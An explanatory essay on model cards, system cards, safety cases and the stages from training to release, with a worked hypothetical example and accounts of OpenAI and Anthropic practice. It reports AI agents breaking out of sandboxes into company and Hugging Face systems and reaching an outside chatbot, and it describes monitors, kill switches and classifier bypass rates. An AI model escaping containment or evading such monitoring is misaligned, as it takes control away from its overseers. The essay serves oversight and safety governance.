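# Safety cases and model cards: how AI developers pass models from research to release

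## What model cards, system cards and safety cases are

A model card is a short standard document in which the developer of an AI model states what the model is, what it is for, how it was tested and where it fails. A system card is the longer report that a developer publishes with a major model, covering the model, its safeguards and its safety tests. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The cards come from machine learning research, where people wanted better records of datasets and models. Safety cases come from hazardous industries such as offshore oil, where regulators wanted operators to show that they were controlling the dangers.

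A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program continues a piece of text. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months so that the model gets better at predicting real text. Engineers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to train further. In this further training, examples and ratings teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Testers measure what the model can do and how it responds to harmful requests. The developer may then add safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm. One example is a classifier, a second program that sorts requests and blocks the dangerous ones. Staff often use the model for real work before outsiders can, which is called internal deployment. External deployment begins when the company offers the model to people or organisations outside it.

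The engineers who trained and tested the model know it best, including which checkpoint a score belongs to and which test broke halfway through. But executives usually decide whether to release it, and they have launch dates and legal exposure to consider and may never have opened a test log. The people who answer for the decision later can be even further from the testing, such as a policy team facing a regulator or a hospital that built a product on the model. Passing knowledge between these groups is hard even for ordinary products. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) cites interviews in which 45 practitioners from 28 organisations named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning systems into production.

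### Model cards

Eight researchers at Google and one at the University of Toronto proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They complained that developers released models with very little information about how well the models worked, or for whom. One of their examples was commercial face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that such systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that computer vision products made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. People discovered these errors only after the products were in use.

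Model cards are based on the datasheets that electronics manufacturers supply with each component, which give its performance under stated test conditions. Other researchers had already proposed datasheets for the datasets used to train models. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the equivalent for the trained model, in one or two pages, with fixed headings that run from the model's version and intended use to its test results and caveats. Above all, they wanted developers to break results down by group. In their sample card for a program that detects smiles, the "smiling" label was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single average would have hidden. A second sample card compared two versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card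 for one version can mislead a user of the other.

Model cards spread widely and are now the default document on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models. Mitchell and colleagues meant the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. On their plan, developers first decide to release the model and then use the card to tell other people about it.

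### System cards

Meta proposed the system card in February 2022. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) describes a card that aims to give an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how data moves between them. Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), illustrates the need for one with an image classifier. The classifier may feed a system that flags harmful posts or one that recommends posts. Its model card is the same in both cases, but the consequences of an error are quite different. Meta's pilot card explained how Instagram orders the posts in a user's feed, and Meta hoped that non-experts would understand it.

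OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses "system card" to mean a report on the risks of a new release and what the company has done about them. Meta had used the term for explanations of a running product, written for its users. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, written for an image generator, cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration. It covers safeguards both inside and around the model, including ChatGPT's refusals and classifiers that check a user's prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) still uses the term this way, opening with the model's new capabilities and then describing its safety measures. The older sense also survives in the work of NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, which describes system cards as disclosures about how a whole AI system, often several models working together, performs a specific task.

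### Safety cases

On 6 July 1988 an explosion destroyed Piper Alpha, a major oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Until then, inspectors had enforced the same rigid regulations on every installation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* (1991). An operator could follow every rule and still miss a danger specific to its own platform. The public inquiry, which produced the Cullen Report, recommended making operators responsible for identifying the hazards on their own platforms and showing how they would control them. Operators would then have to get the authorities to approve the resulting safety case. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulations that introduced this system date from November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993.

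Piper Alpha was one of several accidents behind the change, and the method has since spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for one use of the system in one environment. The ministry distinguishes the safety case, which brings together all of a project's safety information as a set of arguments, from the safety case report, which summarises it. In AI, people tend to use "safety case" for the written document as well.

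*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In its account, a safety case needs an objective, an argument that the developer has met it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. A collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices does not qualify, because neither explains why the evidence is enough. Anyone reading the case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and then it goes to the decision-maker.

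Their sketch of a safety case requires the probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths to stay below one in ten million per year. No test can measure a probability that small directly, so the case needs an argument connecting the test results to the claim. Critics of safety cases focus on this step, saying that an adequate case is very hard to write or review and that a bad one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners in the older industries believe they do. That is weak support for applying the method to AI, where in 2024 there was still no settled way to write a safety case.

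### One test result in three documents

Heron is a hypothetical model that its developer wants to sell to businesses through an API. Testers sent it 200 requests for help with malicious software. With a classifier screening the requests, Heron gave useful help on 4 (2%).

One line of the results in Heron's model card shows that Heron answered 2% of 200 malicious-code requests when the classifier was on. A customer can compare this figure with another model's if the other developer used the same prompts.

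In a section on the 2% figure, the system card explains who wrote the requests, how hard the testers tried to get around the classifier, and what the four successful requests had in common. It also gives the rate with the classifier off (say 31%). The customer now knows much more about the 2% but still has to work out whether it is low enough.

In the safety case, the developer has to state a conclusion, called the top-level claim, and support it. The claim might be that selling Heron to businesses in this way creates no unacceptable risk of a major cyber-attack. The 2% is evidence for one step towards that claim, but it isn't enough to establish that step by itself. Suppose an attacker needs only one useful answer, can send 100 differently worded requests, and has an independent 2% chance of success with each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

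So the developer adds a rule that suspends an account after its third blocked request. An attacker then gets nothing from an account only if the classifier blocks the first three requests, which happens with probability 0.98³, or about 94%. The chance of success per account drops to about 6%. But the argument now depends on attackers being unable to open new accounts easily, since 35 accounts would bring their chance of success back to roughly 88%. The developer therefore needs evidence about its identity checks, which there was no reason to include in either card. All three documents contain the same test result, but the need for this evidence became clear only when the developer tried to use that result to justify a decision.

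### Frontier safety frameworks

Heron's developer should not be free to decide what counts as unacceptable risk while writing the case. Several companies have decided part of this in advance in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a threshold for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy a model above it until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the organisation that introduced the concept in 2023, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025. All twelve policies covered safeguards for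 deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system, and Buhl and colleagues insist that showing the framework was followed is not enough to make a safety case. The developer must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below its thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

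### Documents as interfaces

In engineering, an interface is the agreed point where two parts meet. An electrician can wire a socket without knowing what anyone will plug into it. A document can work the same way between teams by specifying what one team must supply and what another may rely on. If Heron's testers have to enter the version they tested, a sales engineer can rely on the score belonging to that version without asking them. Teams that use the document later should not assume anything about what it leaves out.

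Sociology has a closely related idea, the boundary object. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories about how the environment limits where a species lives. Many of his specimens came from amateur collectors and trappers, who took part as a hobby, for a fee or because they wanted to preserve California's wildlife. Grinnell gave the collectors a standard form and a notebook format for recording details such as the habitat and the time of capture. Professional biologists could use what the collectors sent in even if the collectors didn't share or understand his theories. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things like these forms, which are flexible enough for each group to use for its own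 ends and stable enough that all the groups recognise the same thing, so the groups can cooperate without first agreeing on what the work is for.

Cards fit this description well. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to use them to compare models, policymakers to see how a system might fail, and people harmed by a model to seek a remedy. *Data Cards* (2022), which sets out a similar document for datasets, uses the term boundary object and describes an example. A team had labelled people in 30,000 images by perceived age, and its card recorded that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The team's internal reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. After they asked, the team added a section to the card explaining that such rates were fairly typical for this kind of data, and that 30% of the boxes marking people covered less than 1% of the image.

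The same work describes how cards can lose this stability. Some teams copied an earlier card and left in answers that were wrong for their own dataset. Others deleted questions, or wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. If writers use "N/A" to mean "we don't know" and readers take it to mean "does not apply", the two groups no longer share a boundary object in Star and Griesemer's sense. Star later objected, in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), that much use of the concept had concentrated on flexibility and neglected the rest of the model.

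A safety case fits the description less well. Grinnell's forms succeeded partly because they covered how to collect an animal but not why anyone should want it. The author of a safety case has to write down the reasoning, and a reviewer who rejects it cannot simply use the parts that suit them.

A biologist who doubted a collector's label could also go to the museum drawer and measure the animal, but readers of AI documents often have no way to check the evidence. If Heron keeps its 200 requests private, its customers cannot inspect them and must trust the 2% figure. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that any standard format could prevent misleading results.

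## The stages between a training run and public release

Heron's 2% came from a test at one point in the model's development. A real frontier model spends months in development and goes through several stage reviews, which are points where someone has to decide whether more people and systems may use it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the path to release into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train, test and use a model inside sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. Moving a model to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Research includes both small experiments and the large training run, and external deployment often begins by giving a few outsiders access before everyone else.

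OpenAI uses four layers of protection from training to release: alignment (training the model to behave as its developer intends), sandboxing and other security, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During training, the company cannot be sure the model is aligned, so it relies mainly on the sandbox and monitoring. A model needs access to files, networks and tools to do real work, so OpenAI must then loosen the sandbox's restrictions and depend more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Each stage's review therefore needs more than the evidence from the previous one. If a model behaved well in a sandbox because it could reach nothing, reviewers have learned very little about what it will do with access to an employee's email.

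### Why the early stages now need their own reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attached most of its conditions to release. It set two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reached High in biology or cybersecurity needed security controls during development, but it needed safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. A model that reached High in cybersecurity also needed safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use. Only a Critical model needed full safeguards during development. This order makes sense if the main danger is outsiders misusing a product.

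In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. No system card was due for that model, and a release review would not have covered it.

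The changes that followed mostly affected the research stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that monitoring had until then concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI extended it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.) Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also tightened the isolation of research jobs and began to ask for stronger evidence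 of aligned behaviour throughout training. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring every internal deployment that used tools.

OpenAI said the breach was not the only reason for these changes and that it was tightening its standards generally as its models improved, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also tested the new monitoring on a replay of the recorded activity from the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the engineers who built the monitoring already knew what had happened in July, so it is weaker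 evidence that the system would catch a different kind of incident.

### Exploratory research

Researchers begin with an existing model or checkpoint and an idea to try, such as a new training method or a new test. Most experiments never lead to a product, but they can still be very large. 日本時事新聞 gives the example of OpenAI setting 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Each agent is a copy of a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Ordinary customers run nothing like that, so research can expose behaviour and create dangers that a product never would.

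*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires every research job involving agents to link to an approved safety case. It also explains how the company can stop a job. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique number from a central service called Control Room. The job sends this number with each request to a model, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To end the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room the number and an instruction to terminate, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to models. OpenAI put the switch outside the researchers' code because they rewrite that code all the time, and a safety feature in it could easily disappear.

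Developers also need to test the sandbox. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports findings of all three kinds. These tests evaluate the environment rather than any one model, but developers need to update the results with each more capable model, because a sandbox that contained one model may not contain a more capable one.

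Developers also use small experiments to justify large ones. While OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in August, staff used smaller runs and evaluations to study how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The main readers of those results are the people deciding whether to start the large run.

### The large training run

A large training run requires a design that worked at small scale, a great deal of data and computing power and, for reinforcement learning, a stock of tasks that a program can score. The model then takes an enormous number of actions that no person checks individually. It may not yet have completed its safety and alignment training, as OpenAI's October post points out, so it may not yet refuse requests that the released version will refuse.

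Testers measure dangerous capabilities during the training run and before release. Their findings go into a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads the report. A Critical result is the most serious because the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might be Critical in cybersecurity and applied this rule to each job separately. It continued jobs that met its strictest security requirements and kept a significant number of others paused. Whether that counts as a halt depends on whether those requirements amounted to the Critical standard, which the framework had not defined.

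OpenAI has since argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Six weeks later, the company announced that research jobs needed an approved safety case. The approved documents may well be less rigorous than an aviation engineer would expect from the name.

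A training run can also stop because of what the model does. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the message within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the team took about two and a half hours to stop the work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two further layers of blocking.

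The monitoring had worked, and the delay came after the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If that rule covered the September alert, the team exceeded the limit by about two hours. Control Room will shorten only the last part of such a delay, because its 35 seconds begin when a person or system orders a stop.

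### Internal deployment

A checkpoint that passes the next review leaves the research sandbox. At OpenAI, it can then access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. Its mistakes can now alter the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its other models, whereas in the sandbox they might have ruined an experiment.

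Before this step, testers examine alignment and monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will fake this result" in its notes before faking it is easier to monitor than one that fakes it without saying so. According to 日本時事新聞, some of OpenAI's tests check for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past work by Codex, the company's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in ordinary tasks. OpenAI also installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have. Staff who use Codex must generally turn on a tool that assesses risky actions and sends them back to the user, and monitors watch in particular for confidential data leaving the company.

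At about this point, the 2025 framework also suggests a Safeguards Report on misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in some category and can carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The report would explain to the Safety Advisory Group why the controls should hold even if the model worked against them.

OpenAI then learns from its employees' use of a model how it behaves in real work, before deciding whether to release it. Employees are the first people who can test this, but the test gives the model access to things it could damage.

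Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has also made internal deployment a separate decision. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a "pre-internal-deployment review process" in the chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The chapter claims that catastrophic harm from outside use of a misaligned model is "unlikely compared with internal usage". If this is right, the review before staff get the model matters more for this danger than the review before customers do. The claim concerns misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. The risk that a customer will use the model to help make a biological weapon is separate, and release still increases it greatly.

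The report also reached the public before one of the models it covers. On its coverage date of 15 July, Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5 and available only to Anthropic's staff, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily, including to write software and automate engineering work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, also has a section on internal deployment, but a system card comes out only when the model does. Neither document can serve as a check before internal use. Anthropic published its report in August, when staff already had Model 2, so any decision to give them the model must have been based on something earlier and private.

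### Limited external access

At this stage the developer gives a small number of outsiders access to the model. Some test it, and others are customers whom the developer trusts with more than it will give the public.

The testers may be academics, specialist companies or government bodies. Several groups examined GPT-6.2 before its release, including the UK's AI Security Institute on cyber-attacks and a company called SecureBio on biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through their results in the system card. OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress over the previous model, but a separate evaluation by Sequitur Research found large improvements. Such a disagreement is probably the most useful thing a developer can get from giving outsiders limited access. If OpenAI had run only its own tests, readers would have had no reason to doubt the reassuring result.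 The disagreement doesn't settle who was right, and the developer still decides what to do next.

Outside testing has also begun to move earlier. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the assessors can get checkpoints, training data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Their first assessments focus on training and internal use, according to OpenAI's statement in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An assessor who arrives a few weeks before launch can test the finished model but can't easily find out how training shaped its behavior.

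Developers give trusted customers access so that they can use a model's capabilities, not to have them look for faults. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted cyber-defenders more capability than the public gets, and its Rosalind programme does something similar in the life sciences. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. Limited access of this kind continues alongside general release, so the developer needs two safety arguments for the same model, one that relies on refusals and one that relies on knowing who the users are.

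### General release

General release opens the model to unvetted users, some of whom will try hard to make it do harm. Before this step, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety evaluations and, for its most advanced models, uses an automated attacker to retest how well they resist manipulation. It also reviews the monitoring alerts from internal deployment for changes in how the underlying model behaves, because a behavior seen only twice among a few thousand employees may occur daily with millions of customers.

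Two internal documents support the decision. The Capabilities Report gives the model's rating, and the Safeguards Report explains how the company designed the protections and checked that they work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, estimates the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The public gets the system card, which may draw on the same evidence as the reports.

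A developer can still withhold a model at this stage, for example because its safeguards are inadequate for its capability level or because it behaves worse than the model it would replace. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for the latter reason. After release, the company can restrict an account or take the model down. It can also review past use for patterns that a filter can't detect in a single request, such as several accounts working on parts of the same attack. However, any harm that occurred before the company acted will already have affected real people.

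### When the tested model is not the released model

A model keeps changing as it moves through these stages, because engineers continue training it while others test it, and they often finish the safeguards last. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers, who together covered 45 languages, had access to snapshots of the model for several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The snapshots came from different stages of training and had safeguards at different stages of completion. Early access gave the developers time to fix what the testers found. It also meant that a tester could report a failure that the released model didn't have, or find nothing wrong with a snapshot that was safer than the released model.

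Fixes can also make earlier test results out of date. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. A refusal rate measured before that adjustment doesn't describe how the released model behaves. A measurement of how well the model finds software flaws might still hold, particularly if the testers had switched refusals off. Readers therefore need to know both that the model changed and which results the change affected.

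Suppose Heron's testers measured the 2% in March, on checkpoint 7. In April trial customers complained that Heron refused harmless questions, so engineers trained it further and chose checkpoint 9. In May they loosened the classifier for the same reason, and it then let through 20 of the 200 test requests. In June the company started selling checkpoint 9 with the looser classifier, although nobody had tested the two together.

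In the worst case, Heron answers all 20 requests and its failure rate is 10%. The company still suspends an account after three blocked requests, but an attacker's chance of success per account rises from 6% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Seven accounts now give about the same chance of success as 35 did in March. The 2% in the system card is still correct for the March test, but the argument that relied on it no longer holds.

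To prevent this, the document has to identify the exact checkpoint and the version and settings of every safeguard running during the test. It should say what tools the model had and how many copies worked together, since a test of one agent is poor evidence about 10,000 working together. It should also say how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities (elicitation), because a low score means less after an afternoon of work than after a month. It must also list what changed between the test and the release. For each change, the developer should either repeat the affected tests or explain why the old results still hold.

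Repeating a test is usually the better choice when it takes little time and effort. Heron's 200 requests would take a program a few minutes, and OpenAI repeats its attack tests before release on the same principle. Experts cannot redo months of work for every checkpoint, so the developer has to argue that the change was too small to matter, and a reviewer has to be able to challenge that argument.

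A model can also become more dangerous if the developer connects it to a new tool, even if its weights don't change. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under its rules for Europe, OpenAI must revise its model reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. That obligation depends on someone noticing that a change is large enough to require a revision. Customers can't check this, because the checkpoint may change while the product's name stays the same. The assessors whom OpenAI has promised access to its checkpoints can at least compare the version in the report with the version in use.

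The table sets out the five stages, mainly as OpenAI describes them.

| Stage | What goes in | Main tests | Document | Who receives it | What can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | Existing checkpoint, new method or task | Small-scale behaviour tests; attacks on the sandbox | Safety case for each job with agents | Internal approvers | No approval; Control Room ends the job |
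| Large training run | Proven design, data, scored tasks | Dangerous capabilities, alignment, monitorability | Capabilities Report; safety documentation for the run | Safety Advisory Group | Critical rating; serious monitoring alert |
| Internal deployment | Checkpoint with access to company systems | Particular failures; replays of past work | Internal review; Safeguards Report on misalignment in some cases | Internal reviewers | Failed review; data leak or other alert |
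| Limited external access | Near-final model, or a version with fewer refusals | Independent expert tests | Testers' findings | Developer, later often the public | Serious finding; refusal to approve a user |
| General release | Final checkpoint, safeguards and product | Repeated attack tests; review of internal alerts | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports; system card | Safety Advisory Group and leaders; the public | Inadequate safeguards; worse behaviour than the previous model |

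## What model cards and system cards contain and how complete they are

Customers and outside researchers usually see only the card, not the other documents a developer writes before releasing a model. How much they can learn from it depends on which questions it covers and how carefully the developer has answered them.

### The fields of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections. In a company with separate teams, the work of filling them in would probably divide like this:

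| Section | What it records | Who can fill it in | Who most needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Training engineers | Software developers matching a known bug to a version |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses the model is not for | Product and policy staff | Organisations deciding whether to adopt the model |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and conditions that may change performance | Testers, with privacy and legal advice | People whom the model's errors affect |
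| Metrics | Measures, cut-offs and treatment of uncertainty | Testers | Developers comparing their own models |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the testers chose them, how they prepared them | Testers | Researchers who want to repeat the tests |
| Training data | The same details, where the developer can give them | Data engineers | Researchers looking for sources of bias |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Testers | Buyers and regulators |
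| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Policy staff and engineers | Regulators and affected people |
| Caveats and recommendations | Untested groups, further tests needed | Testers | Anyone relying on the results |

No single team knows enough to write the whole card. The person who ran the tests may not know which uses the sales staff are promising to customers, and those uses determine which tests matter.

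The entry for out-of-scope uses is modeled on the warning labels on food and toys. One suggested warning is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). A company can easily neglect this entry, since filling it in means listing reasons not to use its product.

In the factors section, developers list what might affect the model's performance and what they actually tested, and explain any differences between the two. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card, for a smile detector, lists skin type as a factor that might matter, but has no results for it because the test photographs had no skin-type labels. The card therefore can't show whether the detector has the kind of skin-type failure that Buolamwini and her collaborators had found in commercial products. The caveats mention this gap, so readers can at least see that it exists.

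Companies often keep training data secret, so Mitchell and colleagues asked for basic details about the groups represented in it when the rest was confidential. Their sample card for the toxicity program describes the program's training data as proprietary. Under ethical considerations, they suggested that developers who could not determine a possible harm should record that they had considered it and that it remained unknown.

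### Results for each group

Section 1 left open what Heron's four harmful answers had in common. Suppose the testers wrote 180 of the 200 requests in English and 20 in Swahili. Half of each set asked for new malicious code and half asked Heron to repair code that already existed. The harmful answers fell like this:

| | New code | Repairs | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 180 |
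| Swahili | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Both languages | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 (4%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

Attackers writing in English never succeeded and those writing in Swahili succeeded 20% of the time, so the 2% average is correct but doesn't match what any attacker experienced. Accounts are suspended after three blocked requests. At a 2% success rate, an attacker has about a 6% chance per account of succeeding before suspension. At 20%, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and for Swahili repair requests it is about 78%.

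Mitchell and colleagues distinguish unitary results, which cover one factor at a time, from intersectional results, which cover combinations. In this example, the result for repairs alone (4%) looks harmless and the result for Swahili alone (20%) looks bad. Only the combined result shows where the classifier is failing, and engineers can use it to see what to fix.

Each division leaves fewer tests in each group, which makes the measured failure rates less certain. Four failures in ten Swahili repair requests are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals, which give such a range. Heron's testers would need many more requests to narrow it. Ten languages, five kinds of request and three ways of disguising them make 150 combinations, and testing each with 100 requests would take 15,000 tests. Developers have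 to choose which groups to examine, and the factors section is there partly so that readers can question the choice.

Groups can also suffer from different kinds of error. The smile detector falsely detected smiles on older men, and it missed more real smiles among men as a whole. Which error matters more depends on a person's role. In Mitchell and colleagues' surveillance example, the people watching want the system to miss as few targets as possible, while the people being watched want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting every type of error and explaining which ones the developers tried hardest to reduce.

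### How the form grew

A smile detector performs one task, so its developer can list most of the conditions that affect it. A general-purpose language model is intended for almost any use, including writing software, discussing medicine and operating a computer, and some of its users will want to do harm. Developers of such models now organise much of the model card around dangers, with separate sections on biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the model's own misbehaviour, and describe the safeguards as well as the model.

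Two products can be the same model with different safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covered one model that the company was releasing in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

The documents also grew far beyond the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. One part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview runs from page 15 to page 45, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that part. Few customers will read such a document in full. Anthropic (2026) now also summarizes its findings on each model in a table on its Transparency Hub, which covers capabilities, safety tests and safeguards and is close to the short card originally proposed.

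### Inside the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, begins with an executive summary of the company's pre-release tests, starting with the evaluations required by its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The results on chemical and biological weapons affect how much protection the model needs. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic therefore gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The summary does not list the weaknesses that remain or any that the model has overcome.

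Anthropic also has to judge whether the model could dangerously speed up AI research. It reports that Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1, that it is far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. External testing supported this assessment. A doubling is a definite standard, but the summary gives no estimate of the actual speed-up. Development could be 1.1 or 1.9 times as fast and still fall short of the standard, and the difference matters to a regulator judging how soon the next model might reach it.

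The part on catastrophic harm from misalignment is short. Anthropic rates the risk as low and refers readers to its August Risk Report for the argument. That report covers the period up to 15 July, more than two months before Opus 5.5 came out, so the conclusion depends on the new model not changing the risk much. According to *Section 2*, the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 requires the company to discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects the previous Risk Report, but deciding which models meet that description still takes judgment.

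The cyber results mainly affect what the classifiers block. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. The company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers block. The summary has no figure for how many of a security firm's legitimate requests will fail in the meantime, which a firm considering the model would want to know.

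Under "safeguards and harmlessness", Anthropic reports how the model responds to harmful requests from ordinary users and how often it refuses harmless ones. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). Engineers can use these results to decide where to retrain the model, and a customer running a service for teenagers, for example, can use them to decide which extra filters to add. The summary gives the direction of each change but usually not its size.

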